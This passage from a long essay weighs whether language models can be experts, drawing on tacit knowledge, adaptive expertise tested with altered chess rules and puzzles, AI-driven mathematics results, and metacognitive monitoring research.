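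The nurses' knowledge was tacit, meaning that they used it but had not put it into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist who may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still rides well. In his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi had worked out the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. When the bicycle tips to one side, the rider steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean the turn must be sharper at low speed. In modern notation,

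1/r = g · tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the turn, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Somebody who learns this formula still cannot ride a bicycle.

Some knowledge is called tacit because people have not yet put it into words. The nurses could do so with help, and other nurses learned from the result. Knowing how to cycle is called tacit for a different reason: it has been described, but the description can't replace practice. Polanyi thought that science also relied on tacit knowledge. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he wrote that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

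The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart turned a similar view into a theory of how people acquire skills, with five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience she begins to notice features that the rules don't cover, then makes plans, then sees at once what matters. As an expert, she also sees at once what to do. On this account, an expert who tries to state her rules will mostly repeat the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses.

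Hubert Dreyfus concluded that computers could not become experts by following rules. In an interview quoted in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled that Dreyfus thought computers would never play good chess because they lacked intuition. A computer later beat Dreyfus at chess. The early chess programs won mainly by calculation, so their wins showed that good chess did not require intuition, but not that a machine could have it. Dreyfus was also criticizing programs whose rules people had written, and his criticism applies less clearly to a network that learns from examples.

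### What insiders tell each other

Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack the kind of tacit knowledge that circulates within a group. On their account, new scientific ideas first develop in conversation among small groups of specialists who trust each other. They count emails as conversation once the correspondents know each other in person. Writing comes later, when the group has begun to agree. A language model learns from the writing, so it should be reliable on settled science and unreliable on science still taking shape.

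Know-how can spread before anyone explains it, as happened with an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Many scientists tried to build the laser from circuit diagrams. They put one component, a capacitor about the size of a car battery, on the bench because it was heavy, and the laser did not work. Scientists in contact with a group that had a working laser copied its arrangement, in which the capacitor hung upside down in a metal frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting wire short. A longer wire has more inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, and this laser needed a very rapid pulse. Most of those who copied the arrangement did not need to know this. The inventor probably did, but a general explanation in terms of inductance came only later.

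A model trained on the early diagrams would presumably have given advice that did not work, as would even a brilliant physicist who had read only the diagrams. The laser case therefore shows that being outside the group is a disadvantage, but not that models cannot hold this kind of knowledge. Collins and Thorne partly accept this, saying that people can eventually write such knowledge down but that an active science keeps producing more of it.

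Their other case concerns judgement. In a study that Collins (2014), in *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, published, he sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists called the paper "professionally done". They all declined to study it further. Collins combined their explanations with his own knowledge of the field to produce eight reasons:

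- their training had directed their attention elsewhere;
- something about the style was wrong;
- they had never heard of the journal;
- they had never heard of the author;
- they had never seen this article or a similar one by him;
- he had few scientific accomplishments;
- the journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited each other;
- it was a typical "cranky" paper against relativity, a kind that physicists had stopped taking seriously.

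Collins gave the first reason, based on his sociological work, and the physicists gave the other seven. Collins and Thorne describe the judgements as almost entirely tacit and say that people acquire them mostly through talk within the group. That seems too strong for several of the reasons. A model with a search tool can look up an author's publications, who cites whom, and whether leading physicists publish in a journal. It can also recognise an argument against relativity. Assessing style and deciding how much weight to give each reason are more plausible cases of insider judgement.

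Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, because fringe papers are rare in the mainstream literature. They object that such a statistical test would also reject every radical new idea. Physicists know this risk, and one whom Collins asked mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein". They sometimes take a wild claim seriously when they respect the person making it, as they did when Joseph Weber claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had thought. But physicists who reject a paper because they have never heard of its author would also miss an unknown Einstein. To show that physicists handle this risk better than models, researchers would need to give both a mixture of fringe papers and odd-looking papers that later proved important. Collins and Thorne report no such comparison, though they tested models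 in other ways, including with a modified Monty Hall puzzle.

They do not claim that the barrier is permanent. Models can now process speech, and Collins and Thorne can imagine one joining a community of physicists and learning from its conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. They foresee two problems. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, whereas a model that learned from speech in general would take in much unreliable talk. Collins also still lacks some of the physicists' judgement, because he never had a general training in physics.

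Collins and Thorne also make an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving well-defined puzzles. They expect machines to contribute there, and say that any field in which computers produce new knowledge must be close to this state. This exception could cover the models' proofs of open mathematical problems. But if a machine's success is enough to make a field hypernormal, no discovery by a machine could count against the theory. For the theory to be testable, sociologists would have to classify fields in advance by how much their researchers disagree.

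### Know-how without rules

A trained network can also look like the ideal holder of tacit knowledge, because nobody wrote its knowledge down as rules. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, builds on the contrast with expert systems, the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. To make one, engineers interviewed specialists and turned what they said into rules of the form "if the patient has these symptoms, then consider this disease". Cheng thinks such systems captured only the shallowest layer of expertise, the part that specialists could state. Language models did better because their training stores knowledge in billions of numerical weights without anyone having to state it. Cheng's argument runs:

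1. Suppose a set of rules that people can read fully described what a language model does.
2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and the abilities that make models better must be the ones that people cannot write as rules.

The third step is the weak point, because the historical evidence covers only the expert systems that engineers managed to build. A complete set of rules for a language model, if anyone could write it, would be a far better expert system than any of those. Even the old systems did not always do worse than specialists. In a 1979 test on meningitis cases, evaluators rated the treatments chosen by the expert system MYCIN at least as highly as those chosen by medical faculty at Stanford. Expert systems worked in narrow areas but were very hard to extend.

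Cheng's second argument is based on the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a legendary butcher. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the knife has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed a moment ago. Cheng holds that words and rules can never capture variables that continuously affect one another, because words and rules come in separate pieces. But physicists routinely write equations for such variables. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, fits on one line and describes how the planets continuously affect one another's motion. Cook Ding's skill may be too complicated to write down, but the interaction of its parts does not prove this.

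Models can nevertheless have something very like Polanyi's tacit knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by one method and describes another, much as a cyclist can keep his balance with an entirely wrong idea of how he does it. This does not answer Collins and Thorne, because Cheng's point is about the form in which a model holds its knowledge, and theirs is about which knowledge it has. A model could hold all its knowledge in tacit form and still have none of what physicists share in informal conversation.

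### Learning from what tutors do

If experts' tacit knowledge shows in their behaviour, a model might learn it from a record of that behaviour. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used 700 short extracts from real conversations with pupils in the first five years of school. Each extract ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. In one, a pupil says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point, while the expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three.

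In earlier research, interviewers had asked four expert tutors how they dealt with mistakes and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking into an alternative guide. They also had it write one guide without any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps.

They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave most of them one of the guides, and asked each to reply to five mistakes. The analysis covered 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted the novices' average from the experts':

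| Guide given to the novices | Experts' lead over novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps only | 0.46 |
| Interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than those with the guide from the interviews. GPT-4o's own replies improved too when it followed this guide. They scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies on a measure that also included how human the replies sounded. Newer models from Anthropic gave broadly similar results when they did the whole procedure, but Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not benefit from its own guides.

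This is good evidence that a model can turn examples of expert behaviour into advice that changes what novices do, but weaker evidence that the advice contains knowledge the experts could not express. About four-fifths of the advantage over the interview guide came from higher scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. Many teachers could have given the advice in the model's guide to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. The interview guide included encouragement only as one item in a long list of options, so the novices may simply have found the model's guide easier to follow. When GPT-4o wrote replies using general tips from two university teaching websites, they scored about as well overall as those it wrote using the model's guide, although the model's guide produced more useful replies.

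The scores are also GPT-4o's ratings of the quality of the replies, and they don't measure whether any child learned to subtract. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings broadly agreed with GPT-4o's, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but agreement on usefulness was only 0.54.

An imitator can outscore the experts it learned from. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula applied its clinician's method more consistently than the clinician did.

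### Speed, data and the feeling of being right

Cash and Oppenheimer's claim that models have no room for intuition fails to separate three things that usually occur together in people. The first is speed. As people gain expertise, work that once took effort becomes automatic, so a fast and correct answer is a sign of long practice. A model's speed is much less informative, because it depends largely on the hardware and the length of the answer. The relevant test is whether the model can find a good answer without working through the alternatives. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to choose chess moves without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It was not a language model, but it used the same basic design, and it did what Simon meant by intuition.

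Cash and Oppenheimer have a better argument when they say that experts make accurate inferences from far fewer data points. The chess network learned from ten million games, many more than anyone could play in a lifetime, and language models are trained on trillions of words. But needing many examples to learn a skill is different from needing many facts to judge a case. Claude 3.5 Haiku needed only a few findings about a pregnant woman to activate its features for preeclampsia. Slow learning also doesn't make a skill less real, since a pianist who took twice as long as her classmates to master a sonata can still play it. Needing so many examples is still a serious handicap in a new field, where there are few cases to learn from and, if Collins and Thorne are right, most of the discussion is not in writing.

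Finally, experts often feel that an answer is right. Cash and Oppenheimer consider such feelings important, especially fluency, and doubt that chatbots have them. But Kahneman and Klein found that no feeling reliably distinguishes a correct intuition from a false one, as Kahneman had learned from assessing officer candidates. A system without feelings could therefore still have good intuitions.

The feeling that something is wrong may be more useful. Klein regards the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as one mark of a true expert. Some physicians, for instance, realise that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein explain this as noticing a break in an external pattern, which differs from judging the quality of one's own thinking. A model could do the same without feelings if it detected that the case was unusual before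 giving the usual answer.

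## Adapting when a problem breaks the familiar pattern

An expert who notices that a case is unusual still has to work out what to do. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1986) distinguishes two kinds of expert by how well they do this. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately with procedures they have mastered. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when a problem is unfamiliar. For example, a cook with adaptive expertise can still make a good dinner when half the ingredients are missing.

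Routine experts are still experts, so a model that could not adapt might lack only adaptive expertise. Cash and Oppenheimer set a higher standard by requiring adaptive knowledge for expertise.

### A king that moves two squares

Cash and Oppenheimer illustrate the requirement with a thought experiment in which an expert chess player and a chatbot play a version of chess where the king can move two squares instead of one. They expect the expert to adjust and the chatbot to struggle, because its training set does not include this version of the game.

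If a chess king can reach any square within two steps, it covers up to 24 squares instead of 8. The usual checkmate with two rooks then fails, because one rook guards only the row next to the king, and the king can now cross that row in a single move. A player who understands how the method works can see this. She can also keep much of what she knows, since pawns and knights move as before and an extra rook is still worth having.

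A gap in the training data alone would not explain a chatbot's failure. Chess has roughly 10⁴³ possible positions, and most games soon reach one that nobody has recorded. A model that could handle only positions from its training data would not get through an ordinary game. A chatbot's success with the new king depends on whether it can change one part of what it has learned about chess and keep the rest.

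Cash and Oppenheimer also take the human expert's success for granted. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) tested something similar with bridge players and found that changing the names of the suits caused little trouble. But when they changed the rule about who leads the next round of play, experts' play at first suffered more than novices' did, presumably because they had more habits to unlearn. So experts can also do worse after a rule change, and the size of the drop and the speed of recovery matter more than whether a drop occurs.

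### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4 and three other models. They took 11 tasks and changed a condition in each while keeping the general method the same. They describe a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

that turns an input into an output in a "world" w, meaning the set of conditions that apply. In arithmetic, w includes the number base. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89, but the method of adding each column and carrying is unchanged. A model that has learned this method should do about as well in either base.

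GPT-4 did not, although it improved when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Correct in base 10 | Correct in base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 79.7% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% |

Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had misunderstood the instructions. It gave the next whole number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains only part of the drop. In chess, GPT-4 was 87.8% accurate at judging whether a short opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it could always say where the swapped pieces started.

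GPT-4 also did better on variants that are common in writing, scoring 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models combined some general method with much memorised material. They did not test people, but suggest that people can handle such changes if they have enough time. That is plausible for someone working in base 9 with a pencil and paper, but less so for someone who has to answer immediately.

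More recent models can often adapt when the change only disguises a familiar game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played several versions of noughts and crosses. In one, players take turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to noughts and crosses because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square where every line adds up to 15. One Gemini model played a variant of the number game almost perfectly, although it recognised noughts and crosses in only a quarter of its reasoning traces. At least in the games where it didn't, it was probably working from the rules. The leading models in the study still failed early on at Connect Four, another simple game.

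Old strategies still work when a problem is only disguised, but they can fail when its rules change. In atomic chess, a capture destroys the capturing piece and the pieces around it, so taking a pawn with a queen loses the queen. For *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions in which the best move under ordinary rules is a serious blunder under atomic rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two models from 2026, lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. More reasoning reduced the gap but did not close it.

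The models did far worse when the researchers left the new rule out of the prompt, so they were not ignoring it. In some cases, a model worked out that a move would be disastrous under atomic rules and then chose it anyway. Here the model failed to act on a relevant conclusion it had reached, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer attributed inflexibility to what is missing from the training set.

Co and Konuganti found no such gap in positions they had not selected for a conflict between the two sets of rules. The problem therefore seems to arise mainly where following an old habit and following a new rule lead to different moves. Averaging over ordinary games would make the problem hard to see, but testing only positions with such a conflict exaggerates how often it would matter.

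### Familiar rules and strange positions

Chess can also become unfamiliar without any change to the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from positions that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second came from games that began with ten random moves by each side. For the third, they scattered pieces over the board at random. They then counted illegal moves:

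| Type of position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The third set resembles the random boards that Chase and Simon used to test memory. A chess master loses most of her advantage in recalling such a board but still knows how a bishop moves. On this measure, the models' grasp of the rules, unlike a human player's, seems to depend on familiar positions.

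The test was harsh in that Pleiss and colleagues set both models to their lowest level of reasoning. Nearly half of Claude's illegal answers were moves written in invalid notation, though the overall pattern was the same with a second notation. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost 72% less value per move on average. It still lost about three pawns' worth of value per move on the random boards, compared with about an eighth of a pawn in familiar positions.

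GPT-5's reasoning was also about five times as long for the random boards as for the familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues call this paradoxical because the extra reasoning brought a smaller relative improvement, and they suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. But a person would also think longer about a strange position. Random boards may be harder for everyone, and the study had no human players for comparison.

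*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a small transformer trained only on chess, which kept to legal moves even in positions very unlike its training data. It also adapted to some extent to Chess960, in which the starting order of the pieces is random, and to Horde, in which White has only pawns. The transformer design therefore does not seem to be why general language models break the rules on strange boards. They may do so because they have learned less about chess, or because they learned it from text mostly about normal positions.

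For *Chess Puzzles* (2025), which compares models with people, Epoch AI generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, every leading model found that move in fewer than 40% of them. Five human players, ranging from good club players to a master, each tried 20 of the positions and scored between 40% and 75%. The models did worse than the players, but some of these experienced players also missed more than half of the answers. Developers have released much stronger models since.

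### The Monty Hall game after an apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models by changing a problem's circumstances instead of its rules. They started from the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different box to reveal a goat, then offers to let her switch to the other closed box. She should switch, because her first choice had a one in three chance of being right and the host can always reveal a goat, so the other closed box has a two in three chance of containing the car.

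In 2023, Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT still recommended switching. Within a year or so, it gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne think the answer changed because people had discussed Fraser's version online or developers had corrected the model by hand, not because its reasoning had improved.

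Researchers invented a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025, they told 20 models that the few survivors of an apocalypse had agreed to play the game. The contestant had chosen box A, the host had opened box C to show a goat, and the models had to say whether she should switch. All 20 advised her to switch to box B to improve her chance of winning the car. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what she wanted.

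Collins and Thorne then explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people and asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and set four aside. Two of these gave an answer without explaining it, and the other two respondents had become caught up in disputing the standard solution. The remaining ten people all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, for instance because it provides milk and meat. For a contestant who wants a goat, the odds are reversed:

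P(goat | stay with A) = 2/3

P(goat | switch to B) = 1/3

One person suggested switching to box C, where the goat was already visible. This is the best choice if the game allows it. Two others wrongly put the odds at 50:50. The people were much better at noticing what might have changed, although some were worse at the calculation.

The sample was very small, and excluding four people made the result look neater. If all four had failed to think of the goat's value, the human score would be 10 out of 14 instead of 10 out of 10, still far above the models' 0 out of 20. A more serious problem is that the people had just heard the original puzzle and its answer, while the models received only the new version. Someone who hears the same puzzle again with an apocalypse added is likely to ask why it was added.

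The prompt is also ambiguous, because the survivors have agreed to play the Monty Hall game, in which the car is the prize. A good adviser would mention the goat, but telling the contestant to switch is a reasonable answer to the question as written. In the version with glass doors, that advice was plainly wrong. The 20 models were also not very independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT. The result is good evidence that models of that time commonly overlooked the change in this prompt, but it does not show how often they missed such changes in general.

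Collins and Thorne predicted that models would answer differently within a year or two because their paper would lead people to discuss the puzzle. They would not count this as an improvement in reasoning. As with Sher's simple questions, success on the published puzzle would now mean little, so a fair repeat needs new puzzles. It should test several changes with clear answers and give people and models the same introduction.

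One of Collins and Thorne's own trials also counts against their explanation. Collins gave ChatGPT a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where they were. ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Few people had probably written about that version, and Collins and Thorne admit they do not know how the model did it.

### When a familiar answer gets in the way

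Collins and Thorne call another kind of failure "overshadowing". It happens when so much text repeats one answer that a model gives it even though the question has changed. Their examples come from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with a goat in a boat that holds them both. GPT-4o had the farmer go back and forth, as he must in the well-known puzzle that also includes a wolf and a cabbage.

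These are clearer errors than the advice about the car, but people make similar ones. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. They answer from the familiar story before they notice the wrong name.

Psychologists call the corresponding problem with methods the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. In 1942, Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out water with three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100, which requires filling the second jar and pouring off the first once and the third twice:

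127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems of this type, people received jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. Many used the same long method, though 23 − 3 gives the answer at once.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) found the effect in strong chess players by giving them positions with two ways to force checkmate, one well known and one shorter but less familiar. Many players found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one, though players of the same strength could find the shorter one when the familiar one was unavailable. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. In a related experiment, players said they were looking for a better move, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the move they had already found.

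Inflexibility alone therefore does not distinguish models from experts. But Bilalić and colleagues also found that the effect weakened as players became more expert, and the very best players largely resisted it. Someone who wants to call a model an expert could look for the same trend. Wu and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too, but in spatial reasoning GPT-4 had both the highest ordinary score and the largest drop.

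The effect could be dangerous in medicine, where an unusual detail may rule out the usual treatment. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a test designed to provoke it. Its 100 questions resemble ordinary exam questions but include details that make the familiar answer wrong. Physicians also found the test difficult, averaging 66%. The models, which included versions of o1, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, did worse, although such models match physicians on standard medical exams.

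Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a simpler change, replacing the correct option in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should have noticed it was missing. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and by about 38 for Llama 3.3, which does not reason at length before it answers. People may also find such questions harder, but the study did not include human participants. The difference between the two models suggests that some of this inflexibility comes from answering too quickly.

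### New methods in mathematics

Adaptive experts also invent methods, and models did this in mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post (djbinder, December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

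djbinder found no support for the idea that models mostly search through huge numbers of cases for an exception to a conjecture, which would take persistence but not much understanding. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

An algorithm posted in November 2026 is an especially clear case of a new method. Suppose an engineer wants to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and knows the cost of each of the m possible links. The cheapest network that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. Any method has to look at all the links, so the ideal is a running time proportional to m. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved this on average with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle came very close without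 them, with a running time proportional to

m · α(m, n)

where n is the number of towns and α is a function that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any realistic input. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song have now removed that last factor. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying the work.

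An algorithm is a procedure, so a model that produces a better one is doing what Hatano and Inagaki said adaptive experts do. The model did this on a problem that specialists had worked on for decades. This evidence is limited because we mostly hear about the successes. djbinder's count does not show how many attempts failed, and people checked the spanning tree result.

Mathematics also tests a different part of adaptive expertise from the Monty Hall puzzle, because everyone who works on a famous open problem knows that the usual methods have failed. In the apocalypse, dead cat and atomic capture examples, a model had to notice for itself, or keep in mind, that a familiar answer no longer applied. A system could be excellent at inventing methods when it knows it needs one but poor at recognising that need.

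### Are machines limited to settled fields?

Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is one of the settled, "hypernormal" sciences where they already expect machines to contribute. Mathematicians agree almost completely on what counts as a proof, and software can check one.

But Collins and Thorne also define a hypernormal field as one where only time and resources limit the work, so researchers do not need creativity. This does not fit the problems that models have solved. Skilled people had worked on minimum spanning trees for decades, but they lacked an idea. If Collins and Thorne keep this requirement, mathematics is not hypernormal, and machines have succeeded outside the limits they set. If they drop it, they are claiming only that machines do well where people agree on how to judge an answer, and work in such fields can still involve a great deal of originality.

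The weaker theory has some support. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to trace the consequences of altered facts, such as a change in how some part of the world works. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, though they were far from perfect. Models generally did better on scientific and technical scenarios, which tend to have more stable mechanisms. But settled rules don't guarantee success. The rules of atomic chess are settled, and the models still chose moves they had just shown to be bad.

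A simpler explanation for why models are so good at mathematics is that they get a great deal of practice at it, because developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards wherever a computer can check the answer. On this explanation, models do well where a machine can score the work, and agreement among scientists matters only because it usually makes scoring easier. The two theories make different predictions about a field where researchers agree on methods but results take years to arrive. Collins and Thorne should expect machines to do well there, whereas the practice theory predicts slower progress.

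### Learning after training

People become adaptive experts partly by learning from unusual cases. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so meeting such cases in use doesn't change them. The model can still use what is in its prompt. GPT-4 learned quickly from 16 worked examples, which raised its score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, but it would have needed the examples again in the next conversation.

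The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model learns during a task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a set of interactive environments with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. Pleiss and colleagues report that leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks, yet it got low scores on these puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the standard test software, which did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning. After OpenAI switched to software that kept this reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game. No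 leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

Later scores also depended on the setup. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. In October, EconoTimes reported that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for its provider's own system. These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that models fail as soon as they meet something nobody has written about. The low scores earlier in the year came at least partly from test software that didn't keep what the models had just worked out.

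A surgeon who has dealt with a rare complication retains that experience and can use it with every later patient without looking it up. A model can do something similar only if someone stores its notes and gives it the right ones at the right time, or if developers use the experience in further training. Saved notes may be enough when the lesson fits in a few sentences, such as an unusual rule in a game. They are less likely to replace the practice that taught the neonatal nurses to recognise an infection before they could explain how they did it.

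A model with fixed weights can be an expert on the day of its release, since Grundmann's definition applies at a particular time. But it can fall behind within months if its field moves quickly, unless new material reaches it through search, notes or retraining.

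## What self-monitoring is and how it is measured

The models that chose disastrous moves in atomic chess had the information they needed to avoid them but did not act on it. Psychologists treat getting this information and acting on it as separate abilities. Cash and Oppenheimer's claim that experts catch their own errors involves both.

### Monitoring and control

The standard account, Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), divides thinking into two levels. The object-level does the task, such as recalling a name or solving an equation. The meta-level keeps a running model of the object-level's progress. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level making the object-level start, continue or stop something. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it.

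A student revising for an exam judges how well she knows each item (monitoring) and spends more time on the ones she doesn't know (control). Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled only 49% of the items. If they followed the instruction, the error was in monitoring rather than control, because they stopped when they felt sure but had overestimated how much they had learned.

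Monitoring and control can also occur separately. Nelson and Narens mention a "spylike" system that receives information but cannot act on it. Conversely, someone who checks every answer twice has control without monitoring, because she treats her right and wrong answers alike. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) tests language models for both patterns. It uses a method from Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, who let people decide whether to volunteer or withhold each answer and then checked how well those decisions matched whether the answers were right.

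Some models seem to have control without good monitoring. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes open models whose stated confidence did not reflect errors in their reasoning. When researchers inserted a low confidence rating into the text, the models went back and tried again. But they also did this when their reasoning had been sound, and their results got worse.

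### What people base their confidence on

One might suppose that people judge whether they will remember something by sensing how strong the memory is. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued instead that they infer it from cues, which he sorted into three kinds:

- intrinsic cues are features of the task or material, such as whether two words in a pair are related;
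- extrinsic cues are the conditions in which someone studies or answers, such as the number of repetitions or a time limit;
- mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience of the task, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. Fluency is a cue of this kind.

In one experiment that Koriat cites, people studied related word pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, though they had predicted the opposite. They had based their predictions too much on whether the words were related and too little on the extra practice.

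Mnemonic cues can correct such mistakes, because an answer comes to mind more easily both when the material is simple and when the person has practised it. But they can also mislead, because learners often take ease as a sign of mastery when it does not predict their later performance. Effort can also affect confidence in either direction. According to *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015), people become less confident when an item requires hard work, but more confident when they choose to work hard on it to reach a goal.

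Cash and Oppenheimer doubted that chatbots have feelings such as fluency, so models would have only intrinsic cues and perhaps some extrinsic ones, such as a word limit. They therefore expected models to judge uncertain events in the world well, because confidence about a football match, for example, can rest on the two teams' records. They expected models to judge their own performance badly in tasks such as the drawing game Pictionary, where people can go by how confused a drawing made them. The difference should be greatest after the task, when a person can look back on how it went. Early results for ChatGPT and Gemini broadly fitted these predictions.

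The argument is weak where it infers that a model without feelings has no mnemonic cues. A cue can be useful without being felt, as long as it varies with whether the answer is right. One candidate is the average probability that a model gives to the tokens in its answer, which Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes as a measure of fluency. In a footnote, Cash and Oppenheimer considered the similar possibility that a chatbot might register disfluency when it took longer to process something, but they saw no reason to expect this to go with worse performance. For token probabilities, however, Cacioli found that answers with higher averages were more often correct in the four small models tested. This finding does not show whether a model draws on these probabilities when it states its confidence.

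Cash and Oppenheimer also imagine an analyst who notices that every participant in a dataset gave the same response. Like the physicians who recognise an unusual case, she is noticing an external pattern, which a model could do without monitoring its own thinking.

### Calibration and sensitivity

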